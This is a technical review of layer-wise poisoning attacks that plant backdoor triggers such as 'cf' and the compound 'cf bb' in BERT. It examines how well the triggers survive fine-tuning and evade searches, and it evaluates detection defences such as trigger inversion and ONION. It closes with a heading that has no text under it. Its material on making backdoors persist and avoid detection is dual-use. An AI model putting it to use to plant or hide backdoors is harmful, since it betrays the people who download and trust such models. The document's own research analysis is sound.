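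$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta_k} = \sum_{i=k}^{12} \frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial \theta_k}.$$

Layer 1 thus receives gradient from 12 triggered terms and 12 clean terms, and layer 12 from one of each.

| Layer | Triggered terms | Clean terms | With BadNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 1 of each |
| 4 | 9 | 9 | 1 of each |
| 8 | 5 | 5 | 1 of each |
| 12 | 1 | 1 | 1 of each |

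Layer 1 receives 12 gradients, but this doesn't necessarily mean it learns the trigger 12 times as strongly as layer 12, because the length of their sum depends on their directions. If the gradients had equal lengths, their sum would be 12 times as long as any one of them when they all pointed the same way, about 3.5 times as long when their directions were unrelated, and possibly close to zero when they conflicted.

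This build-up of gradients can make training unstable, so Li, Zhang and colleagues divide each layer's gradient by the number of classifiers that contribute to it, which would be 12 for layer 1 of BERT. *COST-EFF* applies the same correction to a language model. LWP has no such correction, but this may make little difference, because Adam rescales gradients, so multiplying all of a weight's gradients by 12 leaves its steps almost unchanged.

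The extra terms matter more for the direction in which the lower layers move. Under BadNet, layer 1 changes in whatever way helps the final vector. Under LWP, one pair of loss terms depends only on layer 1's [CLS] vector and the shared head, so changes to the upper layers can't reduce that pair's loss.

The value of the loss therefore gives a firmer guarantee than the number of gradients. With two labels, any text that the head gets wrong has a loss of at least ln 2, or about 0.69. Suppose the triggered losses, summed over all 12 layers, average 0.07 per text. No single layer can then have an average above 0.07, so the head must be right for at least about 90% of triggered texts at every layer, which requires the trigger to be detectable in layer 1.

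Even so, the upper layers may not rely on what layer 1 detected, because layer 12 can still attend to "cf" and detect the trigger directly. Training could produce a single detector in layer 1 whose signal passes upwards, or a dozen partly independent detectors, one per layer. Both give a low loss, but fine-tuning might affect them quite differently.

### Deep supervision and early exits

Adding a loss at each hidden layer is an established technique called deep supervision. Lee, Xie and colleagues introduced it in 2014 to help train image networks, whose lower layers often received very weak gradients. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, a 2025 talk looking back on that work, they said they had originally asked whether one can "force intermediate layers to learn classifiable features". LWP uses the same technique to make these layers learn a feature that the attacker chose.

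A related family of models uses intermediate classifiers to save computation. These early-exit models stop as soon as one of the classifiers is confident enough, so an easy text may need only a few layers. LWP differs from both kinds of model in having a single head, and the designs also differ in whether the intermediate losses change the network itself:

| Design | Classifiers | Do the intermediate losses change the main network? | Weight of each intermediate loss |
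|---|---|---|---|
| Deep supervision (Lee, Xie and colleagues) | One per layer | Yes | Set by hand; the loss switches off once it is low enough |
| Joint training (Kaya and colleagues) | Six internal, one final | Yes | Rises during training, and ends higher for later classifiers |
| DeeBERT | One per layer | No | Equal |
| LWP | One for all layers | Yes | Equal |

*RomeBERT* (2021) explains that DeeBERT, an early-exit version of BERT, is trained in two stages. The whole model is first fine-tuned with the last layer's loss, then frozen while the intermediate classifiers are trained separately. If an attacker poisoned a model in that order, the second stage would plant nothing new in the lower layers because they are frozen. The added classifiers might learn to spot the trigger, but a user who wants an ordinary BERT would discard them. ElasticBERT is closer to layer-wise poisoning because,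 according to *A Survey of Early Exit Deep Neural Networks in NLP* (2025), its developers attached the pretraining losses to every layer from the start.

LWP's simple head may help the attacker for a similar reason. *ACL* (2026) gives each intermediate classifier in an early-exit BERT model its own attention module, because this improves the results at the middle layers. In a poisoned model, such a module could detect "cf" by itself, and the detector would be lost when the classifier was removed. LWP's linear head takes only the [CLS] vector as input, so BERT's own layers have to detect the trigger.

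*Fast and Accurate FSA System Using ELBERT* (2022) calls adding up the layers' losses with equal weights the conventional method, but learns a weight for each layer instead. Kaya and colleagues gave their earlier classifiers less weight because these had less capacity to learn. LWP weights all layers equally, so layer 1's poor performance on ordinary text counts as much as any error at layer 12.

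The best evidence that summed losses change the lower layers comes from Kubaty, Wójcik and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train Your Multi-Exit Model?* They first trained networks the usual way, with only a final loss. They then added intermediate classifiers and trained either the classifiers alone, with the main network frozen, or everything together. When a small vision transformer, an image model with an architecture like BERT's, was limited to an average of 25% of its normal computation, its ImageNet accuracy was 10.2% with the main network frozen and 49.5% with joint training. At full computation, the accuracies were 78.4% and 78.3%. Joint training had put much more information about the labels into the early layers while barely changing the final output's accuracy.

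Another measurement by Kubaty and colleagues, this time in a convolutional network (ResNet-50), suggests the opposite. They compared each classifier's gradient with the total gradient. When they trained the main network first and then trained everything together, the later classifiers dominated, and the early layers mainly supported them. LWP also starts from a trained network, so its lower layers may learn the trigger partly to support the upper layers. Neither result transfers directly to LWP, because these networks had separate classifiers and no backdoor, and BERT's pretraining is a different task from classification. But a trigger word is a much simpler feature than the category of an image, so I expect the lower layers to learn it more readily.

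### What must still happen after release

When the user fine-tunes the model, the only loss is at the last layer. LWP most directly protects the lower layers' part of the backdoor, which is to put the trigger's signal into the [CLS] vector. The upper layers must still carry that signal to a head that the user trains, and fine-tuning usually changes the upper layers and the head most.

If the trigger's signal enters the [CLS] vector by layer 3, and each of the nine layers above passes on 90% of it after fine-tuning, only about 39% (0.9⁹) would reach the head. Real layers don't weaken a signal at such a regular rate, and 39% might still be enough, because the trigger only has to outweigh the evidence in the rest of the text. But small losses in the upper layers could together disable a backdoor even if fine-tuning barely changed the lowest layers.

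People who fine-tune BERT usually attach a new head with random weights, though a user with the same labels might keep the one that came with the model. Li and colleagues don't say which they did. A new head hasn't been trained on the trigger, and the user's clean data can't train it to link "cf" to the attacker's chosen label.

The trigger can still work with a new head because of how the poisoning arranges the final vectors. During poisoning, the same linear head has to label both ordinary negative reviews and triggered texts "negative", so training pushes their vectors in the same direction. When the user's new head learns to recognise ordinary negative reviews, it will probably rely on something close to that direction and so misclassify triggered texts as negative. But the vectors have 768 dimensions, and the user's training may find another way to separate the labels, particularly if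 it also changes the top layers. This explanation also assumes that the user's labels roughly match the attacker's, since a backdoor that means "negative" has no obvious effect on a model that sorts news by topic.

RIPPLe's penalty on conflicting gradients might help with the upper layers, where the poisoning and the user's task are most likely to compete. Li and colleagues write that it could be added to the loss at each layer "without contradiction", but they didn't test the combination because their main aim was to poison the first layers. They also don't say which gradients the penalty would compare. Since the user's loss exists only at the last layer, it would be natural to compare each layer's poisoning gradient with the gradient of that loss rather than with that of a clean loss at the same layer.

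## How well did the planted trigger survive fine-tuning?

Layer-wise poisoning preserved the trigger clearly better than BadNet or RIPPLe in five of the eight dataset combinations that Li and colleagues tested. In the other three, it made little or no difference. Even where it helped, the trigger survived only partially. After clean fine-tuning on SST-2, the trigger flipped 56.5% of positive reviews to "negative", compared with 18.0% for RIPPLe and 12.0% for BadNet.

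To imitate the user, Li and colleagues fine-tuned each poisoned model on clean data for three epochs with a batch size of 32. They used a learning rate of 1e-4 for sentiment and 5e-5 for spam, both well above the 2e-5 used for poisoning. They then inserted one trigger at a random place in each test text. The attacker had either the user's own dataset or, as a proxy, the other dataset for the same task. The spam datasets were Enron emails and Lingspam, which comes from a linguistics mailing list. For spam, a flip means the model labels a triggered spam message "not spam".

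The table gives the LFR for single-word triggers. The last column gives the LWP model's score on ordinary text, with the unpoisoned model's score in brackets. These scores are accuracy for sentiment and F1 for spam (F1 falls with both missed spam and false alarms).

| User's data | Attacker's data | Unpoisoned LFR (%) | BadNet | RIPPLe | LWP | LWP on clean text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | SST-2 | 8.9 | 12.0 | 18.0 | 56.5 | 89.5 (92.5) |
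| SST-2 | IMDB | 8.9 | 14.4 | 16.0 | 51.0 | 90.5 (92.5) |
| IMDB | IMDB | 8.6 | 17.7 | 24.5 | 44.0 | 88.6 (93.5) |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 8.6 | 11.0 | 11.5 | 15.0 | 90.0 (93.5) |
| Lingspam | Lingspam | 0.7 | 82.1 | 85.2 | 81.2 | 99.0 (99.5) |
| Lingspam | Enron | 0.7 | 44.2 | 36.2 | 79.2 | 99.4 (99.5) |
| Enron | Enron | 0.4 | 33.6 | 20.4 | 48.4 | 98.4 (99.0) |
| Enron | Lingspam | 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 98.7 (99.0) |

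The proxy rows are the most realistic, because an attacker will seldom have the user's own data. IMDB worked almost as well as SST-2 itself against a user fine-tuning on SST-2, and Enron worked well against a user fine-tuning on Lingspam. Neither pairing worked in reverse. With SST-2 as the proxy for IMDB, LWP reached 15.0% and RIPPLe 11.5%. With Lingspam as the proxy for Enron, no method exceeded 2.4%.

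When both sides used Lingspam, LWP did slightly worse than the two older methods, but all three did well, probably because fine-tuning on Lingspam is too short to move the weights much, so a backdoor doesn't need special protection to survive it. The version in *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning* (2022), a benchmark of attacks and defences, has 2,604 training messages, which gives about 250 steps in three epochs. At a learning rate of 5e-5, a weight can move by about 0.012 if every step moves it in the same direction. The corresponding figure for SST-2 at 1e-4 is about 0.63, roughly 50 times as large.

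### How many of the flips does the trigger cause?

The unpoisoned model's LFR of 8.9% is an imperfect baseline, because the poisoned models make more mistakes on ordinary text. Li and colleagues don't report how those mistakes divide between positive and negative reviews.

Clean accuracy limits how much of the LFR can come from ordinary errors. If half the test reviews are positive and the model gets a share $e$ of all reviews wrong, it can get at most a share $2e$ of the positive ones wrong. Any part of the LFR above $2e$ must come from inserting the trigger.

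| User's data | Attacker's data | Method | Clean accuracy (%) | Most that ordinary errors could explain | Measured LFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | SST-2 | LWP | 89.5 | 21.0 | 56.5 |
| SST-2 | SST-2 | RIPPLe | 91.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| IMDB | IMDB | LWP | 88.6 | 22.8 | 44.0 |
| IMDB | SST-2 | LWP | 90.0 | 20.0 | 15.0 |

A model's errors are unlikely to be this lopsided, so the trigger probably has a larger effect than the limit guarantees. LWP's trigger clearly survived in the first and third rows, but it may have had no effect in the last row.

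The loss of clean accuracy also makes the attack easier to notice. With the user's own data, LWP lowered accuracy by 3.0 points on SST-2 and 4.9 on IMDB, compared with 2.1 and 2.6 for BadNet. With proxy data, the methods lowered accuracy by similar amounts, around 2 points on SST-2 and 3.5 on IMDB. For spam, LWP lowered F1 by at most 0.6. A user would probably notice a gap of three to five points, but only if they had also fine-tuned the official BERT for comparison.

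### The advantage appears mostly at high learning rates

Li and colleagues also varied the learning rate on SST-2. At 2e-5, the backdoors from all the methods survived. Those from BadNet and RIPPLe began to fade at 5e-5 and fell below 50% at 7e-5, while LWP's held up best up to 1e-4. The researchers stopped at 1e-4 because the model no longer learned the user's task properly at higher rates.

The sentiment results in the main table therefore come from the harshest setting that Li and colleagues considered usable. Its learning rate is twice the highest that Devlin and colleagues recommend, and Li and colleagues give 2e-5 to 5e-5 as the normal range. Within that range, the older backdoors still flipped at least half of the triggered reviews. LWP therefore helps an attacker less in practice than the gap between 56.5% and 18.0% suggests, and it matters most against a user who raises the rate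 on purpose to remove a possible backdoor. Against that user, nearly half of the triggered reviews no longer flipped even with LWP.

The learning rate was the right setting to vary. *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) concluded that it was the only hyperparameter with a pronounced effect on the success rate of weight-poisoning attacks, in line with Kurita and colleagues' results.

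The curve doesn't show how the amount of training affects the trigger's survival. Li and colleagues trained for three epochs throughout, but a user with ten times as much data would take ten times as many steps in those epochs at the same learning rate.

### One trigger in a long text

Li and colleagues attribute the weak results on IMDB to the length of the reviews, which average 230 words in their data, compared with 10 for the SST-2 texts. They tested this by inserting more triggers into each review.

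| Method | LFR with one trigger per review (%) | With five | With ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| LWP | 15.0 | 40.4 | 55.7 |
| BadNet | 11.0 | 26.7 | 37.0 |
| RIPPLe | 11.5 | 14.5 | 17.5 |

The table presumably continues the experiment with models poisoned on SST-2, since its figures for one trigger match those results. With ten triggers, LWP did about as well on IMDB as with one trigger on SST-2. So some of the backdoor had survived fine-tuning, but one trigger was too weak to activate it.

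The difference between the poisoning texts and the test texts probably matters more than length alone. A single trigger reached 44.0% in the same long reviews when the attacker had poisoned the model on IMDB, so length can't be the whole explanation. If attention in the lowest layer weighted all tokens equally, one trigger would make up about a tenth of the average in a 10-word text and less than half a percent in a 230-word review. A model poisoned on long reviews has to learn to give the trigger extra weight, which a model poisoned on short texts doesn't need to do. This would also explain why IMDB was a good proxy for SST-2 but SST-2 was a poor one for IMDB.

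However, the experiment lacks a control. Ten nonsense strings might confuse any classifier, and Li and colleagues don't report how the strings affect an unpoisoned model. They also describe the strongest condition as a trigger "between every 10 words", which in a 230-word review would mean about 23 triggers instead of 10. Either way, a reader would notice the insertions much more easily than a single "cf".

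### Weaknesses in the comparison

The main table gives each result as a single number, with no spread over repeated runs. For SST-2, Li and colleagues tested on the development set, which has 872 sentences, about half of them positive. With about 440 texts, the choice of sentences alone gives an LFR a margin of error of roughly three to five points either way.

Retraining the model with a different random seed adds more variation. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi, 2025) did report this spread for backdoored BERT models fine-tuned on SST-2. It was ±4.0 points for a backdoor triggered by sentence structure and ±2.1 for one triggered by writing style. Variation of that size could easily produce LWP's 3.5-point lead on IMDB with SST-2 as proxy, or its 4-point deficit on Lingspam, but not its 38.5-point lead on SST-2.

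A more serious problem is that Li and colleagues compared their method with RIPPLe without embedding surgery, the step that turns it into the stronger RIPPLES. They considered a comparison with RIPPLES unfair because surgery "directly changes the embedding vector of popular words". But surgery changes the embedding of the rare trigger word, using the embeddings of words associated with the target label. In Kurita and colleagues' harsher setting, this step raised the LFR by 13 to 23 points.

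RIPPLES uses embedding surgery, which also changes the model near the input, below layer 1. That would have made it the most informative comparison for LWP, which relies on planting the trigger there. The experiments leave RIPPLES out, so they show that LWP beats two methods that compute their loss at the last layer, but not whether it beats a simpler way of changing the bottom of the model.

The comparison also doesn't control for the amount of poisoning. LWP trains on 12 triggered losses per text and BadNet on only one, so LWP may plant a stronger backdoor as well as placing it in lower layers. Training BadNet for more epochs, or giving its triggered loss more weight, would have helped to separate the effects of strength and depth.

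The abstract claims that "previous defense methods cannot resist" the attack. Li and colleagues tested the attack against a user who changes the fine-tuning settings or searches the vocabulary for single words that flip labels. The search finds LWP's single-word triggers but not its compound ones. They cite defences built specifically against backdoors but didn't run any, so the claim is much broader than their tests.

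### Did anyone else get the same result?

Later papers disagree about whether LWP survives fine-tuning, and some never tested it. Chapagain and colleagues cite it as a backdoor that persists through further fine-tuning, but their experiments use two other attacks. *Pruning and Malicious Injection* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) groups it with attacks that clean fine-tuning can remove, but the retraining-based attack it uses for comparison is BadNets. Neither claim adds to the evidence Li and colleagues had published.

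Several other groups tested LWP, but mostly with so little clean training that almost any backdoor would have survived. *Fine-mixing* (2022) used a single-word version and fine-tuned the poisoned BERT on 64 clean examples. The ASR stayed at 100% on both SST-2 and QNLI, as it did for an ordinary trigger word planted with BadNets.

*Diffusion Theory as a Scalpel* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows how weak such a test is. After 100 steps of fine-tuning at a learning rate of 2e-5, on eight examples per class, the average ASR of a plain trigger word in BERT fell from 98.65% to 98.60%. The paper also tests LWP, but it reports the ASR only after two defences designed to remove backdoors, so the results don't show how well LWP survives ordinary fine-tuning.

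*Defending Pre-trained Language Models as Few-shot Learners against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) tested LWP with compound triggers on RoBERTa-large. The user had 16 examples per class and adapted the model with prompts, which recast classification as filling in a missing word. LWP's ASR averaged 96.0% over five datasets, compared with 94.9% for BadNets, which did better on two of them. LWP therefore works on a larger encoder, but it had no real advantage over BadNets in this test.

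*A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning* provides the most useful replication. It reimplemented LWP with its compound trigger and fine-tuned the poisoned BERT on the full versions of the two sentiment datasets and two datasets for detecting toxic posts, OffensEval and HSOL. The table compares LWP with RIPPLES and with Embedding Poisoning (EP), which changes only the trigger word's embedding.

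| Attacker's data → user's data | RIPPLES ASR (%) | EP | LWP |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB → SST-2 | 100 | 100 | 90.57 |
| SST-2 → IMDB | 16.81 | 20.18 | 61.02 |
| OffensEval → HSOL | 3.86 | 100 | 92.03 |
| HSOL → OffensEval | 100 | 100 | 72.38 |

LWP was seldom the strongest of the six attacks in the benchmark, and it had the lowest attack success rate (ASR) when the attacker used HSOL and the user fine-tuned on OffensEval. But its ASR never collapsed, while that of RIPPLES collapsed twice and that of EP once. An attacker who can't know the user's data may value that consistency more than a perfect score on some tasks.

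On IMDB, part of LWP's 61.02% flip rate may be ordinary error, because its clean accuracy was only 85.58%, compared with 93.04% for RIPPLES. By the earlier argument, errors alone could produce a flip rate of at most 28.8%, so the trigger had a substantial effect. RIPPLES' flip rate of 16.81% is close to the 13.9% that errors alone could produce.

The fine-tuning settings also differed between attacks. LWP was tested with a learning rate of 1e-4 and a batch size of 32 for three epochs, and the other two with 2e-5 and a batch size of 4 for two epochs. Because of the smaller batches, the other two went through about 11,250 steps on IMDB's 22,500 training reviews, against 2,110 for LWP. If every step moves a weight in the same direction and the learning rate stays constant, the weight moves by about 0.21 in total for LWP and 0.23 for the others. If the directions are random, it moves about twice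 as far for LWP. The fine-tuning therefore differed less than the learning rates suggest, and the comparison on IMDB is reasonably fair to the older methods.

The benchmark's figures are also much higher than the original ones. With the compound trigger, Li and colleagues reported 42.0% for an SST-2 user attacked through IMDB and 13.8% for the reverse, using the same learning rate, batch size and number of epochs as the benchmark. Differences in the data may explain some of the gap. The benchmark's SST-2 has 6,920 training sentences instead of about 67,000, so fine-tuning on it takes about a tenth as many steps. Its sentences also average 19 words instead of 10, which may make a trigger learned on SST-2 easier to detect in long reviews. But the rise from 13.8% to 61.02% on IMDB is large and suggests that LWP's survival depends heavily on details of the data and implementation that neither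 paper tests separately.

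## What does a trigger made of two words add?

A trigger made of two words defeats a search that tests one word at a time, but it's much less clear that it makes a backdoor harder to erase. Li and colleagues presented this compound trigger as the second half of their attack, alongside the layer-wise loss. It is meant to hinder users who suspect a backdoor and search for the trigger.

### The search it was meant to defeat

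Kurita and colleagues published a simple search for trigger words together with their attack. The user inserts one vocabulary word into a sample of texts, measures the LFR, and repeats this for every other word. Some words flip labels in any model because of their meaning. "Terrible", a common word, will turn some positive reviews negative. So the user plots each word's LFR against its frequency in a large collection of books and looks for rare words with a high LFR.

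On SST-2 and OffensEval, the triggers were easy to distinguish from other rare words. They were harder to distinguish on Enron because the backdoor was weaker. Kurita and colleagues expected that triggers of several words would require better defences.

Li and colleagues ran a similar search with the words in SST-2, and neither word of the compound trigger stood out. In one of their examples, the model rated a review 98% positive with "cf" inserted, and 99% negative with both "cf" and "bb" inserted a few words apart.

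### Teaching the model to ignore either word alone

If the poisoned texts all contain both words, the model can reach a low loss by reacting to "cf" alone. Li and colleagues therefore add texts that contain only one of the two words and keep their true label. With the labels in the published formula corrected, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{12}\left[\mathcal{L}_P\!\left(F_c(\hat{H}^i), Y^T\right) + \mathcal{L}_{FT}\!\left(F_c(\tilde{H}^i), Y\right) + \mathcal{L}_{FT}\!\left(F_c(H^i), Y\right)\right],$$

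where the middle term is new and $\tilde{H}^i$ is the [CLS] vector at layer $i$ for a text with only one of the two words.

Because the loss applies at every layer, even layer 1 has to distinguish one trigger word from both. It could do this with a threshold. Suppose each trigger word adds 1 to some number, and a feed-forward unit outputs only the excess over 1.5. One word then gives 0 and both give 0.5. But "cf" inserted twice might also activate this unit, since it responds to the number of trigger words and the loss includes no texts that repeat one of them. A user might therefore find each trigger word by testing words one at a time, inserting each two or three times, though Li and colleagues didn't try this.

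Other work confirms that the one-word texts are necessary. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) had already built triggers from logical combinations of words in their TrojanLM attack, described in *Trojaning Language Models for Fun and Profit*. They trained BERT to misclassify comments containing both a chosen noun and a chosen verb. After full fine-tuning on clean data, the model correctly classified only 64% of comments containing just one of the two words. Training on one-word examples raised this to 95%. For XLNet, another pretrained model, the figure rose from 27% to 98%.

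A whole sentence used as a trigger has the same problem, since part of it can also activate the backdoor. In *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) planted a backdoor in BERT that was triggered by a 14-word sentence about a cinema trip. The full sentence had an attack success rate (ASR) of 96.0%, and the fragment "I have watched this movie last weekend" still reached 92.7%. Their own attack uses three words, with extra training texts that contain any two of them. They warn that these texts must cover both labels, because if every text with "cf" alone were positive, "cf" would become a trigger for "positive".

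In Li and colleagues' models, one of the two trigger words alone still did not activate the backdoor after fine-tuning. On SST-2, accuracy was 87.5% on ordinary text and 87.9% on text with one of the two words inserted.

### What a search for pairs would cost

BERT's uncased vocabulary has 30,522 tokens, which make

$$\frac{30{,}522 \times 30{,}521}{2} = 465{,}780{,}981$$

unordered pairs. Suppose a user tests each candidate on 100 texts and the computer classifies 1,000 texts per second:

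| Search | Candidates | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Every single token | 30,522 | 51 minutes |
| Pairs from the 3,000 rarest tokens | 4.5 million | 5 days |
| Every pair | 466 million | 18 months |
| Every set of three | 4.7 trillion | 15,000 years |

Li and colleagues describe the growth in the work of searching for the trigger as an exponential explosion. The work does grow exponentially with the number of words in the trigger, but a second word multiplies it by a fixed factor of about 15,000. That is too much for most users, but not for a company that could spread the search over several hundred processors. The second row matters more, because Li and colleagues chose rare strings for both words, and a user who guesses this can skip most of the vocabulary.

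The protection also depends on keeping both words secret. Once a user has found "cf", they can insert it into every text and repeat the single-word search, which takes another 51 minutes.

### Do two words survive fine-tuning better?

Li and colleagues tested compound triggers with the same datasets and fine-tuning settings as their single-word triggers.

| User's data | Attacker's data | Single-word LFR (%) | Compound LFR (%) | Change (points) |
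|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | SST-2 | 56.5 | 54.5 | −2.0 |
| SST-2 | IMDB | 51.0 | 42.0 | −9.0 |
| IMDB | IMDB | 44.0 | 39.0 | −5.0 |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 15.0 | 13.8 | −1.2 |
| Lingspam | Lingspam | 81.2 | 91.2 | +10.0 |
| Lingspam | Enron | 79.2 | 92.0 | +12.8 |
| Enron | Enron | 48.4 | 72.4 | +24.0 |
| Enron | Lingspam | 2.4 | 32.2 | +29.8 |

The compound trigger did worse in all four sentiment tests and better in all four spam tests. The last row is the most striking because every single-word method had failed there. On SST-2 with the user's own data, the compound trigger also lowered clean accuracy by two more points, so more of its flips could be ordinary errors.

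Li and colleagues suggest that the compound trigger forces the model to learn a connection between the two words, and that fine-tuning doesn't easily erase this connection. This is an assumption they didn't test, and it doesn't explain why the connection should help with spam but not with sentiment. The spam models also had a lower fine-tuning learning rate, so the difference may come from the learning rate rather than the task.

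The number of inserted words is another possible cause. A compound trigger inserts two odd strings into the text instead of one, and more insertions had raised the LFR on long film reviews. But the compound trigger did slightly worse on those same reviews. Inserting a single-word trigger twice would have been a useful control, as would testing a compound trigger with the BadNet loss, since Li and colleagues combined compound triggers only with LWP.

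TrojanLM offers some independent support for their explanation because it uses compound triggers without a layer-wise loss. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained GPT-2, a text generator, to produce toxic language when a prompt contained the trigger. They compared partial fine-tuning, which leaves the poisoned language model unchanged, with full fine-tuning.

| Trigger | Toxic responses after partial fine-tuning (%) | After full fine-tuning (%) |
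|---|---|---|
| One noun | 97.0 | 73.7 |
| Noun and verb | 94.9 | 78.8 |
| Noun and adjective | 94.0 | 79.8 |

The two-word triggers started slightly lower than the single-word triggers and ended five or six points higher. With 800 prompts per figure, chance alone is unlikely to explain that gap. In the toxicity classifiers, however, full fine-tuning lowered the ASR by less than five points for every trigger, so a second word could have helped only a little.

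Yang and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. They poisoned BERT on one dataset, fine-tuned it on another for three epochs at a learning rate of 2e-5, and measured the attack success rate.

| Attacker's data → user's data | One rare word (%) | Fixed sentence | Three separate words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon → IMDB | 95.7 | 96.1 | 94.2 |
| Yelp → IMDB | 96.2 | 96.0 | 40.2 |
| Jigsaw → Twitter | 34.4 | 100.0 | 99.9 |

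They explain the collapse in the second row by saying that a large model memorises a fixed sentence more easily than a pattern of independent words, which is nearly the opposite of Li and colleagues' view. They say the rare word fails in the third row because some swear words in abusive posts contain the trigger string, so clean fine-tuning can overwrite its effect. Their three-word attack also changes only the embeddings of the trigger words, and a method that trains the layers as well might link the words more firmly.

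On this evidence, a second trigger word can help or hurt a backdoor's survival, depending on the task and how the attacker plants the backdoor. The effect in Li and colleagues' spam results is large, but it doesn't show that compound triggers are generally harder to erase.

### Finding the words without trying every pair

A user doesn't have to test every pair, because the model's gradients can guide the search. This approach is known as trigger inversion. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, replace each unknown trigger word with a weighted mix of all 30,522 token embeddings. The weight of token $j$ in the mix for unknown word $i$ is

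$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(w_{ij}/\lambda)}{\sum_{k}\exp(w_{ik}/\lambda)},$$

and the search adjusts the numbers $w_{ij}$ until the mixes push a few clean texts towards a suspected target label.

The temperature $\lambda$ controls how concentrated each mix is. At a high temperature, many tokens share the weight and the loss changes smoothly, which makes it easy to reduce. But nobody can type a blend of thousands of tokens, so the method lowers the temperature in steps until a single token holds nearly all the weight. If the loss rises along the way, the method returns to a higher temperature, adds random noise and tries again.

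The search for a two-word trigger adjusts 61,044 numbers without listing the 466 million possible word pairs. Shen and colleagues scanned each sentiment model in about 200 seconds and correctly classified 95% of the models as clean or poisoned.

A compound trigger makes gradients less helpful for finding the trigger. Let $x$ and $y$ be the weights on "cf" and "bb" in their respective mixes. If either word worked alone, the backdoor's strength might be $x + y$, and the gradient for $x$ would be 1 from the start. If the backdoor needs both words, its strength is more like $xy$, and the gradient for $x$ is $y$. A search that starts with equal weights has $y = 1/30{,}522$, so its initial gradient towards "cf" is very small.

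Shen and colleagues tested this difficulty on Yang and colleagues' attack, which activates only when all its trigger words are present. They tested 40 models, half of them poisoned, and classified 87.5% correctly, compared with 95% for triggers made of a sentence structure and 100% for triggers made of synonym substitutions. The losses of clean and poisoned models were closer together, so Shen and colleagues raised the detection threshold from 0.3 to 1 to separate them. Compound triggers are therefore harder to find this way, but the method still detects most of the poisoned models.

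A backdoor that fine-tuning has partly erased may be harder to detect than an intact one. Shen and colleagues deliberately weakened the backdoors in a set of sentiment models to an ASR of 53%, and their detection method then classified only 65% of the models correctly, where guessing would give 50%. LWP's compound trigger had an LFR of 54.5% after fine-tuning on SST-2. A user would probably do better to run the search before fine-tuning, with a new classification head trained on top of the frozen downloaded model.

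PICCOLO, another inversion method, looks for likely trigger words rather than the exact trigger. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), it finds these words using gradients and then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them. Over 3,839 models it reached a ROC-AUC of about 0.9, meaning that it rated a random poisoned model as more suspicious than a random clean one about 90% of the time. A compound trigger could weaken the final check, since the poisoning trains the model to ignore each word on its own. A more basic limit is that PICCOLO's list of candidate tokens is incomplete. *CSO-LLM* (2026) left PICCOLO out of its test on the trigger "mb", one of Kurita and colleagues' five strings, because the list doesn't include it.

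Zhang and colleagues tried a cruder gradient search against TrojanLM. It looks for one embedding that flips labels, and they counted it as a success if any trigger word was among the ten tokens nearest to that embedding. On BERT, the search succeeded for 25% of one-word triggers and for 19% and 31% of the two kinds of two-word trigger. On XLNet, it succeeded for 38% of one-word triggers and 6% of each two-word kind. The rates are roughly multiples of an eighth or a sixteenth, which suggests very few trials. The BERT results don't show that a second word protects a trigger, perhaps because the search can then succeed by finding either word.

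Newer methods search over real tokens directly. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, start from a short list of promising single tokens and extend them one at a time. To avoid words like "terrible", they check how closely a candidate's effect inside the model resembles that of ordinary text from the target class. This takes much less computation than testing every combination, but it only works if the first token has some effect on its own, and the extra loss term in Li and colleagues' attack removes that effect.

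*LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) tested the phrase "Tell me seriously" on four language models of up to 12 billion weights. The CSO method scored between 24 and 30 out of 30 at recovering the phrase's three tokens, while a baseline scored between 7 and 19. Both methods recovered the single word "seriously" every time. These are good results for a phrase of ordinary words, but a phrase may be easier to recover than "cf" and "bb" if parts of it have some effect on their own, as fragments of Yang and colleagues' sentence did.

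*BadLLM-TG* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write possible triggers. It identifies the target label from how a model learns poisoned training data, so it doesn't suit a user who has only clean data and a poisoned model they downloaded.

### Filters that inspect the text

A user can also leave the model unchanged and check each incoming text for words that don't belong. ONION, a filter from 2020, removes one word at a time and measures the change in perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the text. A word whose removal lowers the perplexity sharply is a likely trigger.

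Yang and colleagues worked out why rare strings are so exposed, using a simple language model that predicts each word from the one before. Let $T$ be a text of $m$ words, $f(w)$ the frequency of word $w$ in the language model's training text, and $p(a,b)$ the probability of its two neighbours appearing side by side. Up to a factor very close to 1, their bound on the perplexity after removing $w$ is

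$$\mathrm{PPL}(T \setminus w) \le \mathrm{PPL}(T)\left[\frac{f(w)\,\mathrm{PPL}(T)}{p(a,b)}\right]^{1/(m-1)}.$$

Suppose the perplexity is 200, the trigger has a frequency of one in a billion, and the pair formed by its neighbours has a probability of one in 100,000. The bracketed term is then 0.02, so removing the trigger lowers the perplexity by at least 32% in an 11-word text and at least 1.7% in a 231-word text. Even in the longer text, the trigger can still stand out from the other words. When Yang and colleagues flagged the most suspicious tenth of the words in each text, they caught a rare-word trigger in 99.96% of IMDB reviews, but in only about 70% of posts in two toxic-post datasets, which contain other rare words.

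A trigger made of two rare words, such as "cf bb", is harder to find by searching the model but probably easier to block in the text, because a filter has to catch only one of the words. If the filter catches each rare word 70% of the time, independently, a single-word trigger gets through 30% of the time and a two-word trigger only 9%.

### Two ordinary words

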